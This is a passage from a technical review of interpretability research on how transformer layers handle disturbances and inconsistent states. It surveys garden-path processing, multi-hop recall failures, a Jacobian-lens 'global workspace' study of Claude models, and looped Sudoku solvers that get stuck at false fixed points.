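Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made a more specific change to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They added a vector for a concept, such as origami or betrayal, to the states at one sentence. In later layers, the cosine similarity between the altered and normal states returned toward 1, and the difference along the added direction decayed roughly exponentially.

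The cosine could rise just because the residual stream grows. The decay along the added direction is better evidence of recovery, since adding unrelated content wouldn't shrink that component. But the decay doesn't mean the information disappeared. In a related test, Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence they had altered. The logit lens at the last token gave the correct answer in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% by chance. Later layers had carried the effect of the change to another position and turned it into an answer, even as the component along the original direction shrank.

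Small disturbances can also grow. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly altered the embedding of one token in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. The difference from the normal run grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. Phi-4-mini behaved the same way. In the middle layers, doubling the original disturbance doubled the difference, so within the tested range there was no sign that the model corrected larger errors but left smaller ones alone.

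They traced the growth to the attention and MLP sublayers, both of which can enlarge a disturbance. Normalization counteracts this by removing the part of the disturbance that only lengthens or shortens the state and dividing the rest by the state's length. But this affects only the copy that a sublayer reads, and the full disturbance continues in the residual stream.

These studies are compatible if later layers move a disturbance into new directions. The total difference could then stay large while the part along the disturbance's original direction, or within a particular plane, shrinks. This is a conjecture, because the studies used different models, kinds of disturbance and measures.

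A later study by Fernando and Guitchounts shows how growth and loss can occur together. They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to estimate how a small change at the bottom of the network affects the final state, then calculated the product's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share most of the response. It was 6.7 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so training produced much of this narrowing.

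They interpret the Llama result as meaning that only about seven directions survive from end to end. But effective rank is a relative measure, so a low value means that a few kinds of change dominate the outcome, and other content may still survive. For example, if a stack stretches one direction tenfold and leaves another unchanged, the effective rank of the two is only 1.06, even though the second has survived intact.

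### Correct content or a typical state?

If later layers bring a displaced state back, they could be restoring what the text requires or only pulling the state toward values that are common at that depth. The two look the same for most texts, because the states that most texts produce are by definition the common ones.

Restoring correct content and pulling toward typical states have different effects when the correct content is unusual. If a story places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a mechanism that restores correct content should return a disturbed state to Rome. A pull toward typical states might move it to Paris, and could weaken "Rome" even in an undisturbed state. Such a pull would make the representation more stable but less faithful to the text.

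The experiment in *Transformer Dynamics* can't distinguish between these possibilities. The normal paths of different texts lie close together in the plane that Fernando and Guitchounts used, so a state that returns to one prompt's path also returns to the average path. The inserted states also had average values in all other directions, so they contained almost nothing specific to the prompt. Recovery within the plane therefore doesn't show whether the missing content came back.

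Other results suggest that layers pull representations toward a typical state. Most of the eigenvalues that Patrawala and colleagues measured were negative, so the layers oppose small changes in most directions. In the same study, the next layer was the main one to oppose ordinary contributions, and the layers after it mostly left them alone or reinforced them. By contrast, the concept vectors that Hahami and colleagues added kept fading over many layers. The difference would make sense if layers preserve familiar patterns better than foreign ones, but the two studies measured different things, and neither checked whether the content was correct.

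Some evidence suggests that models can restore specific content. In Gupta and colleagues' patching experiment, Pythia-6.9B still gave the right kind of answer after losing an early state. When Zhang and colleagues disturbed four small looped transformers, one corrected nearly all of its overwritten results. Such recovery requires an intact source for the right value, such as another token, and a mechanism that carries the value to the damaged position.

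## Global agreement: what attention heads can reconcile

Only attention can carry content to a damaged position, and in most language models the causal mask lets it do so only from earlier positions to later ones. This limits the kind of agreement that the layers can reach across a text.

### A misreading stays where it is

Under a causal mask, the state at a word such as "bank" can't depend on the text that follows, however the model is trained. If a later word shows that this state encodes the wrong sense, no layer can use that word to correct it.

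A later position can compute its own corrected interpretation of earlier words. At each layer, its heads read the states of earlier positions at that layer. These states are close to the words themselves in low layers and contain interpretations of the words in higher layers. The later position can therefore recompute the meaning from the words or derive an adjusted version of an earlier position's interpretation.

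The same rule applies to text that the model writes. If it gives a wrong date and then adds "sorry, I meant 1815", the correction occupies new positions, and heads at later positions can attend to both the error and the correction. Repeating a passage can help for the same reason. In the second copy of "The bank of the river", the word "bank" comes after the first copy's "river", so its state can include information from that earlier "river".

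Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so the states at "river" and "bank" can each change in response to the other in the first layer. This doesn't guarantee agreement, because all positions update at once from the same earlier states. If two positions hold different readings and each adopts the other's, they still disagree. An encoder also gets only as many rounds of revision as it has layers.

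### "The horse raced past the barn fell"

A garden-path sentence leads readers to expect one structure but has another. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers first take "raced" as the main verb and stumble at "fell". The sentence means that the horse that was raced past the barn fell.

| Position | Text available there | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| horse | The horse | The horse is probably the subject |
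| raced | The horse raced | The horse ran or, less likely, somebody raced it |
| barn | The horse raced past the barn | The same two readings, and the sentence could end here |
| fell | The whole sentence | The horse fell, and "raced past the barn" describes which horse |

The state at "horse" needs no revision, because it fits both structures. The state at "raced" may be wrong. If it encodes only that the horse was racing, not being raced, it contradicts the reading that the model can form at "fell", and no layer can remove the contradiction. If it encodes both readings with different strengths, those strengths are out of date, but the state doesn't contradict anything.

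Suppose a question follows, such as "Did somebody race the horse?" Heads at the question can read from "raced", from "fell" or from both. The model can therefore answer correctly even if the representation at "raced" still holds a wrong interpretation, as long as later heads give more weight to "fell".

### What heads copy and select

Reconciling two conflicting states requires detecting the conflict and changing at least one of them. An attention head's weights can depend on whether two states match, but its output is still a weighted average of what it reads, and that output goes only to the query position.

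Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which continue repeated text. Suppose "Harry Potter" occurred earlier and the text has now reached "Harry" again. A head in a lower layer has marked every position with the token before it, so "Potter" carries the mark "Harry". The induction head attends to the position with that mark and copies "Potter" into the prediction. If "Harry Styles" also occurred earlier, the head may split its attention between the two surnames and raise the scores of both. Selecting and copying tokens this way doesn't determine which Harry the text refers to.

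Pronouns require a different kind of match. In "Anna thanked Ben because he had helped", a head at "he" can give most of its weight to "Ben", which fits a masculine pronoun, and copy Ben's features. The two positions then agree because one contains a partial copy of the other. In "Paul called Sam because he was lost. Sam gave him directions", the second sentence makes it clear that "he" was Paul. If the head at "he" copied Sam's features instead, that state stays wrong, and a head at "him" has to attend to "Paul" without relying on it. Linking an attribute to an object is similar. After "a red box and a blue ball", a head at a later "box" can copy "red" rather than "blue" only if an earlier layer has attached each colour to the right noun.

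Subject–verb agreement shows more exactly what a head can do. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model must predict "are" at the position of "cabinet", so a head there has to fetch whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose plural is +1 and singular is −1. If the head gives "keys" a weight of 0.9 and "cabinet" 0.1, it writes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which favours a plural verb. With equal weights it writes 0 and leaves the verb's number undecided. "Cabinet" remains singular in both cases, which doesn't conflict with the head's output because that output concerns the expected verb.

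If an experimenter flips "keys" to singular before the head reads it, the head writes −1, and the model should predict "is". The head carries the change from "keys" to "cabinet", but changing the predicted verb at "cabinet" has no effect on "keys", so the head enforces consistency in only one direction.

None of these heads reconciles two states by itself. An MLP can respond to a particular combination of features, such as a plural subject with a singular verb, but it works on one position at a time, so heads must first bring the features together at that position. Copy suppression heads come closest to correction because they weaken a prediction that earlier layers made, but they too change only the current position.

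### Both readings at once

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B process garden-path sentences. They excluded encoders, which see the words on both sides of each word and so don't have to read from left to right. Earlier studies they review found heads whose attention follows particular grammatical relations, but no head that parses sentences in general.

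They started with 72 sentences of three types, but dropped the "horse raced" type after a first test because Pythia-70M gave low probability to both of the next words used to tell the readings apart. An example of one remaining type is "After the politician signed the bill", where a comma would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make the bill the subject of a new clause. An example of the other is "The guitarist knew the song", where a full stop would mean that the guitarist knew the song itself, while "was" would begin a clause about the song.

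Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find the features in Pythia that most affected the difference between the two probabilities. Most of those in the lower layers detected single words. The upper layers contained features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses, which distinguish the two readings. In the "signed the bill" sentences, the model's preference reversed when they switched the subject features on and the object features off at the final noun, and adjusted the clause features to match. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

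While the sentences were still ambiguous, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. Some sentences must have activated features for both readings, because the two shares couldn't add up to more than 100% if every sentence had activated features for only one. A separate probe, trained to recover grammatical structure, also gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. The representations therefore didn't converge on a single reading over successive layers, which is sensible because the next word may support either.

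Hanna and Mueller asked yes-or-no questions about complete sentences to test how models interpret them once the ambiguity is resolved. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because somebody fed the chicken to the boy, but people often say yes. Gemma answered 83.3% of questions correctly for one sentence type and 70.9% for the other, while Pythia scored at chance (50%).

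Hanna and Mueller found little sign that Gemma reached its answers by repair (reusing the features for the two readings and favouring the right one) or by reanalysis (building new grammatical features from the words). The features that mattered for the answers overlapped with those that had mattered for the ambiguity by 0% for one sentence type and 0.2% for the other. Changing the earlier features barely affected accuracy, and the most influential new ones mostly promoted "Yes" or "No" regardless of grammar.

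This is evidence against a mechanism that resolves the sentence into one structure and then answers from it. However, the selected features don't fully reproduce the models' behaviour. A set that did would have a faithfulness of 1, but Pythia's two sets scored 0.20 and 3.48, and Gemma would need more than 1,000 features to approach 1. The search could have missed reanalysis spread over many weak features, and Hanna and Mueller say they can't rule this out.

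### Intermediate answers that arrive too late

A model can also fail to combine facts because it runs out of layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To name Yoko Ono, the model first has to identify the performer as John Lennon. Everything it needs comes earlier in the text, so the causal mask isn't the obstacle.

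They built 82,020 of these two-step questions and tested six Llama and Pythia models. For each model, they removed questions it could still answer with part of the wording missing, since a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may be relying on a loose association. They read states using Patchscopes, which inserts a state into another prompt and has the model describe what the state represents.

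The state at "Imagine" yielded the intermediate answer, John Lennon, in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the question. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, for questions the model got right, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9. The researchers blocked attention between the two positions and also looked for the intermediate answer at the last token. Both tests showed that information usually passed between the positions in the middle layers.

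This suggests how a model can store both facts and still fail. Suppose that the MLPs in layers 5 to 15 store the model's facts about spouses. If "John Lennon" becomes available at layer 8, the remaining MLPs in that range can still use it to look up the spouse. If it becomes available at layer 20, they have all already run.

Biran and colleagues tested this idea by back-patching. They recorded the state at one position in a late layer, then ran the same question again and inserted that state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the layers in between could work on the more advanced state. They tried this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. For 32–66% of these questions, depending on the model and position, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer.

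That figure measures potential, because it counts the best of many attempts. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and choosing the right pair requires knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues expect written step-by-step reasoning to work much better and don't consider back-patching a practical method. The selection also helps explain why back-patching looks better than the training-free loops discussed earlier, which had to use the same layers for every question.

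The evidence is mixed on whether the intermediate answer appears later when a model gets a question wrong. It appeared later in four of the six models, by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but by only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and slightly earlier in the other two.

*Back Attention* (2025) traces many failures to conflicting scores at the stage where the model extracts the final answer, and proposes letting lower layers read the states of higher ones, which they normally can't access. This improved accuracy in four pretrained models across five datasets, and a one-layer transformer with the added connection matched an ordinary two-layer one. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) describes a related problem in LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model. These models use early MLPs to recall facts about an entity named in text, but not about one shown in a picture. Gemma-3-12B and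 Qwen2.5-VL-7B use them for both, so the problem depends on how the model combines images and text.

The steps may not follow a strict order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that at the last token, later answers in the chain are often easier to decode than earlier ones, even in shallow layers. Earlier averages from Biran and colleagues hint at the same pattern. On correctly answered questions in three of their four Llama models, the final answer appeared at the last token roughly one to five layers before the intermediate one did. The intermediate answer had usually appeared at "Imagine" by then, so the last token may not need a readable copy of it.

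A correct intermediate answer doesn't guarantee a matching final one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that models often retrieve the intermediate entity but don't use it in higher layers. The residual stream can therefore contain "John Lennon" alongside an answer that doesn't fit him. Csordás and colleagues also found that models don't seem to use deeper layers when a question requires chaining more facts.

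### The Jacobian lens

Different computations are more likely to give compatible results if they all read the same intermediate answer. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported evidence of such sharing in several Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to a state affects what the model is likely to say, now or later. For layer l, they calculate

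J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

and read a state h as

lens(h) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l) · h))

where W is the output matrix. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. If a direction raises the score of "orange" by 3 in two contexts, but changes the score of "paint" by +1 in one and −1 in the other, the averages are 3 and 0. The lens then associates the direction with "orange".

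This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of states that can be formed from a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. The part of a state that lies in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation, so most of the variation in the stream lies outside it.

The readouts were meaningful only in a band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readouts were mostly noise, and later ones showed the next token. Within the band, the readouts contained concepts that persisted across several tokens and often appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Most of the measurements that define the band come from the lens, so the band's lower edge could reflect a failure of the lens in early layers.

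One experiment found the same edge without the lens. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, in varying proportions. In early layers, the state at that position changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38 on the 100-point scale, it stayed close to what one country would have produced, then switched abruptly to the other at some proportion.

Here later processing turns an ambiguous state into a definite one. But a half-and-half country never occurs in ordinary text, so a general pull toward familiar states could have the same effect. The result also differs from that for garden-path sentences, where both readings stayed active. However, those tests used different models, and in a real sentence there can be good reason to keep two readings open.

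### Editing what several computations read

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. Let V hold the lens directions for two concepts and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse, so that c = V⁺h gives the state's coordinates along them. The edited state is

h + V · (swap(c) − c)

The edit swaps the coordinates for "spider" and "ant", for example from 3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 3, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, the edit produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

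The model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has the answer, because swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% of the stack earlier than swapping the answer. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The steps also appeared in order when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The readout showed 21 first, 42 about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

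The main evidence for sharing comes from applying the same swap to different questions. Replacing France with China changed the answer for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps put the fitting answer first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries, which were strongly present in the J-space, and poorly for number words.

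Swapping the country shows that different computations can read the same format, which is important, but it doesn't show that they all read a single copy. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. That doesn't follow, because the researchers applied the swap at every position and through a band of layers, so it would have changed any number of copies that used the same direction. They also asked each question in a separate prompt.

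Some attention heads seem to specialize in moving this content between positions. The researchers scored heads on how strongly and how faithfully they pass on lens directions, and selected the top 1% in the band. When the researchers switched off those heads, 67% of the top 25 readout tokens survived at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The rate at which the model could report a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%. These heads can spread the same content to many later positions, but because they were selected for faithful copying, they would spread a mistake just as well.

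Suppressing the J-space damaged some abilities much more than others. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and performance on summarization, translation and analogies fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

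### One pass, without loops

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which specialized systems share a small amount of information by broadcasting it to one another. The researchers state that a transformer differs in that it broadcasts "within a single feedforward pass rather than through recurrent loops". They argue that a stack can imitate a recurrent process for as many steps as it has layers. After that, the model can only continue by writing tokens and reading them back.

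In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, consider the lack of recurrent activity in transformers a key difference from the brain, though they agree that depth and generated text may partly make up for it. In the brain, information that enters the workspace also strengthens activity in the circuits that extracted it. A transformer's later layers can't act on its earlier ones in this way, so a conclusion in the workspace can't revise the states it came from.

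Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the study hadn't demonstrated ignition, the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace. The researchers then added the experiment with blended countries, which Dehaene and Naccache accept as a sign of such a transition.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed another reply to the same collection and replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda finds the evidence for a kind of working memory strong, but considers the lens only an approximate way to read it. The lens reveals which variables a model holds, but little about how the model computes them. For example, a list that contains "door", "open" and "closed" doesn't show whether the model has contradicted itself about one door or correctly represented two different doors.

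### Does shared access enforce agreement?

Computations that read the same content will often agree because they share an input. If the model enforced consistency, a change to that content would also have to either reach everything that depends on it or be undone by later layers.

The researchers' experiment with Spanish passages comes close to testing this. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the tokens of a question. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages. The edited part of the representation and the part that controls the writing now implied different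 languages, and the later layers didn't reconcile them.

The experiment on line length gave the same result. When the researchers changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties, the model's answer changed from 46 characters to 65, but it still broke its lines in the same place. Because the researchers held the count at its new value at every position, these experiments are a better test of whether a change spreads than of whether the model would undo it.

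A model can also represent a conflict without resolving it. The researchers found pairs of outcomes where Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one, then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the readout right after the choice, yet the model went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases. When they started the answer with a factual error instead, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. Any correction came in new text and left the states at the error unchanged.

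In their reply to the study, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream. In a stream, the current contents help determine what enters next and keep the whole coherent. Representations in a set can each be widely available while having little influence on the others. Butlin and his colleagues see strong evidence for a set and only suggestive evidence for a stream. They point out that the results on attention heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the shared content.

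The best evidence that one part of a state can bring another into line comes from a control experiment. The researchers split the representation of an intermediate answer into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping only the outside part changed the final answer in 28% of trials. When they also held the J-space part at its original value, this fell to 6%. So in some trials, later layers had updated the J-space to match the edit, and the new answer depended on that update. In most trials the edit had no such effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether the layers responded to a mismatch or wrote the outside part's content to the J-space as they would have without one.

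## Consistency that can be checked: puzzles with explicit rules

Testing whether later layers of a language model repair a contradiction is hard because nobody has a complete list of which parts of the representation must agree. Sudoku's rules provide such a list. The solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that no digit occurs twice in any row, column or 3 × 3 box. The clues of a proper puzzle allow only one solution, so a full grid that keeps the clues and breaks no rule is correct. Global consistency therefore has an exact definition, which an experimenter can check after every iteration.

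Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, measure violations with a conflict count. For each digit d and each row, column or box u, they count how often d occurs in u and add up the surplus:

E = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

A row with three 5s adds 2 to E. E is zero only if the grid breaks no rule. E does not count changed clues, so a grid that changes a clue but breaks no rule also has an E of zero.

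Even when the count is low, small improvements may not lead to the solution. Suppose we swap two digits that share a column and a box in a solved grid. The column and the box still contain every digit once, but each of the two rows now repeats a digit, so E is 2. Correcting only one of the two cells repairs its row but creates a repeat in the column and another in the box, which raises E to 3. Correcting both brings E to 0. A process that changes one cell at a time and never accepts a higher count would stay at 2.

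### A small network that runs in a loop

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, the network that most of this research examines. HRM has 27 million parameters and consists of two four-layer transformers, one that updates a low-level state and one that updates a high-level state. In the standard setting, each cycle updates the low-level state twice and then the high-level state once, and two cycles make up a segment. HRM runs up to 16 segments, each continuing from the high-level state that the previous one left. Every low-level update also receives the puzzle again, which is the input injection described earlier. HRM has no causal mask, so every cell can influence every other cell.

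After each segment, the output step turns the high-level state into a full grid, and training compares that grid with the solution. This teaches the network to produce a usable answer at every segment, so the intermediate grids are easier to interpret than logit-lens readouts.

Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 1,000 puzzles from a collection called Sudoku-Extreme, plus rearranged versions of them. A fast conventional solver has to backtrack an average of 22 times on these puzzles. HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles. Applying the same blocks repeatedly seems essential to results like this. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a stack of 42 different blocks, which solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of new ones. Two blocks applied 21 times solved 32.6% of new puzzles with the same number of block evaluations. HRM's hierarchy of two networks matters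 less, since *Less Is More* (2025) replaced them with a single smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and reached 87.4%.

Training a loop exactly means tracing each error back through every earlier update, which takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues trace it only through the last update of each module. To justify this, they assume that the state has reached a fixed point z* = F(z*, x; θ), where F is the update, x the puzzle and θ the weights. Differentiating both sides gives

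dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ = (I + J + J² + …) · ∂F/∂θ

where J describes how F responds to a change in the state. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, I. For example, if F(z) = 0.5z + θ, the fixed point is 2θ and the true derivative is 2. The one-step gradient gives 1, which has the right sign but half the size.

The derivation applies only at a fixed point, so a segment that receives a solved state should not change it. Training might still work if the segment does change it. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) compares HRM to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image in separately trained steps. On this view, each segment only has to learn to improve the state it receives.

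### Solved puzzles that come undone

Ren and Liu tested whether HRM keeps a correct solution once it finds one. On the hard test puzzles, later segments did not change the output once it was correct. They then blanked out a single row or a single cell in complete grids, and HRM kept the solution only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the answer in the first two segments and then replaced it with a wrong one. It was also sometimes wrong at every segment with only one cell missing, which is possible because nothing in the architecture forces it to copy the clues.

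They attribute HRM's failures on simple puzzles to training only on very hard ones. During training, HRM encountered nearly solved grids only when its own earlier segments produced them, which happened mostly late in training. To test this explanation, they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the missing digits filled in. These failures disappeared, and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. This is good evidence that the network has to learn to stay at the solution, and that running in a loop isn't enough to keep it there.

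### Smooth averages, sudden solutions

HRM's loss, averaged over the test puzzles, fell smoothly from segment to segment, as expected if refinement were gradual. But on individual puzzles, the loss dropped quickly at first, then stayed on a plateau for many segments. In the successful cases, it finally fell to zero within one or a few segments.

An average can hide such jumps. Suppose each of ten puzzles has an error of 1 until the network solves it and 0 afterward, and the network solves one more puzzle at every segment. The average error falls steadily from 1 to 0.9 to 0.8 and so on, although no puzzle ever has an error between 0 and 1. The median loss curve for English idioms in GPT-2 XL, discussed earlier, could hide jumps in the same way.

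The same problem affects some of the evidence for gradual refinement in HRM. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, froze the high-level state after a chosen segment. Freezing it early lowered cell accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and freezing it later lowered accuracy by less. They interpret this as progressive refinement, but the averages would look the same if the model solved each puzzle in a single jump, at different segments for different puzzles.

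A looped network can also improve gradually rather than in a jump. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) shows one puzzle on which the number of correct cells rose from 31 to 53, 60 and 74 before the network completed all 81. On another puzzle, the network got stuck with 43 correct. Two puzzles are too few to show which pattern is typical.

A sudden drop in the loss also doesn't prove that the network found the solution by luck, since it could make deductions in its hidden state before the output changes. If it does, puzzles that need longer chains of deduction should take more iterations. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) found this pattern in an iterative network that isn't a transformer, with a correlation of 0.85 between chain length and the iteration at which the network solved the board. A recursive version of the same network solved 80% of the boards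 at its first stage, so even closely related networks may work differently.

### False fixed points

Ren and Liu projected HRM's states onto the two directions in which they varied most and distinguished four kinds of trajectory:

| Kind | What the state does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few segments and stays | Correct |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point for many segments, then leaps away | Correct |
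| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a fixed point | Wrong |

The last kind shows that a stable representation can still contain contradictions, because the network has converged on a grid that breaks the rules.

For one puzzle with a non-trivial success, Ren and Liu started the network from many points in the projected plane. It reached the correct solution in one or two segments when it started nearby, but from points near the false fixed point, it stayed there for many segments or never left. When they computed E across the plane, they found that the false fixed point was a shallow local minimum. E rose slightly before falling to zero on the straight line from there to the solution, as it does when the swapped digits in the example above are corrected.

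Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM works by reducing the number of conflicts. For E to be an energy function in the sense used earlier, every update would have to lower it, and a local minimum in one plane for one puzzle doesn't establish that. Rodrigues and Kang found that simple classifiers could tell with about 88% accuracy, from HRM's state, whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule. But deleting the directions that the classifiers used had no more effect than deleting random ones. The state therefore contains information about violations, but this experiment gives no evidence that the network uses it to correct them.

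It is also unclear how many failures are false fixed points. Rodrigues and Kang tracked 93 solved and 107 failed puzzles. In the solved puzzles, the update size fell from about 3.0 to 0.09, while the failed ones kept oscillating. Rodrigues and Kang connect this oscillation to Ren and Liu's false attractors. But a state that keeps oscillating has not settled, so most of these failures look more like the trivial kind.

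In another experiment, they replaced the high-level state at segment 4 with one from a different puzzle. Cell accuracy fell by 60.6 points from 78.3%, even though the network kept receiving the original clues, and the output moved toward the other puzzle's constraints. Setting the state to zero at a single segment reduced accuracy much less, by between 6.8 points at the first segment and 26.0 at the last. Apparently, HRM can rebuild much of a missing state from the clues but is less able to replace one that already encodes the wrong puzzle.

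The output step doesn't enforce the rules either, because it chooses the best digit for each cell separately. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), a version of TRM failed on 469 of 1,000 puzzles, and every failure was a complete grid that broke the rules. A conventional search solved 223 of those failed puzzles by trying the network's top four digits for each blank and accepting only legal combinations. The correct digits were often still among the network's candidates, but the search was needed to find a consistent combination.

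### Giving the network more attempts

If HRM often gets stuck near a false fixed point, starting somewhere else should help. Ren and Liu gave it new attempts at the same puzzle by relabeling the digits, for example swapping 3s and 7s, and then reversing the change in the answer. Relabeling doesn't affect the rules of Sudoku, but HRM has a separate learned vector for each digit and treats the result as a new puzzle. Ren and Liu also ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in the second half of training. They chose the final answer by majority vote among the runs that the network's own stopping rule had ended.

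| Attempts | Original training | With easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Nine relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The two methods also raised accuracy on a maze task from 74.5% to 93.3%. On this task, HRM nearly always found a path in the first few segments or not at all, so late jumps were rare. Its main problem was keeping its solution stable.

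### Guessing or refinement?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be "guessing" instead of "reasoning". They argue that most segments on a plateau make no substantial progress, and that extra attempts would matter less to a system that reasoned deliberately toward the answer. Others describe the same network differently. Wang and colleagues thought its intermediate Sudoku grids resembled a depth-first search with backtracking. Ge and Liao see rule violations gradually disappear from those grids and write that the model "isn't guessing and checking; it's genuinely refining". Rodrigues and Kang call the process constraint-aware iterative refinement.

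"Guessing" is misleading if it suggests random attempts. A puzzle with 55 blanks has 9⁵⁵ possible fillings, so random guessing would almost never solve it, whereas a single run of HRM solves more than half of the test puzzles. HRM could still be refining its solutions even though extra attempts help. Many optimization programs improve a solution until they reach a local optimum, then start again from another point, because the success of each run depends on where it started.

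Ren and Liu are right, however, that more segments don't reliably improve the answer and that HRM doesn't search systematically. A systematic solver records which options have failed and tries others. HRM's extra attempts are set up by the experimenter, and none uses information from earlier ones. The evidence fits a network that refines its state toward a nearby stable point, which may not be the solution.

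Later work supports this description. Huang, Geng and Kolter trained a TRM-style network from random starting states with a little added noise. It solved 86.4% of the puzzles with 16 iterations and 93.0% with 64. With 128 starting states per puzzle, it reached 99.8%. They could choose among the runs by taking the one whose state was changing least. This worked well after their training, but in the original network that run was often wrong, and a majority vote could do better. They therefore treat a small change as evidence that the network has converged, but as evidence that its answer is correct only if training has linked the two.

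Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, studied how to escape from failed states. Adding random noise to such states in TRM did not solve any of the puzzles they tested. Restarting with a tentative digit added to the clues worked much better, as when a person tries a 4 in one cell to see what follows. Combining these restarts with equivalent versions of the same puzzle raised accuracy from 86.0% to 99.7% without checking the answers against the rules. They also proved that, in separate networks for 4 × 4 Sudoku, changing the input can make a false attracting fixed point disappear.

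Some failures are temporary, though. When Shi and colleagues ran TRM for 6,400 steps and took the answer with the highest confidence, it solved 98.1% of the Sudoku puzzles. On a maze task, the same method lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 85.1%.

### Iterating on the answer itself

HRM iterates on a hidden state, and a separate output step turns that state into digits. Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, remove this separation. In their geometric fixed-point model, the state of each cell is a list of probabilities for the nine digits, plus 16 extra entries for intermediate results. The clues stay fixed, and each step moves the state part of the way toward the network's new prediction:

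p ← (1 − β)·p + β·F(p)

With β = 0.7, a digit whose probability is 0.2 and whose new prediction is 0.8 moves to 0.62.

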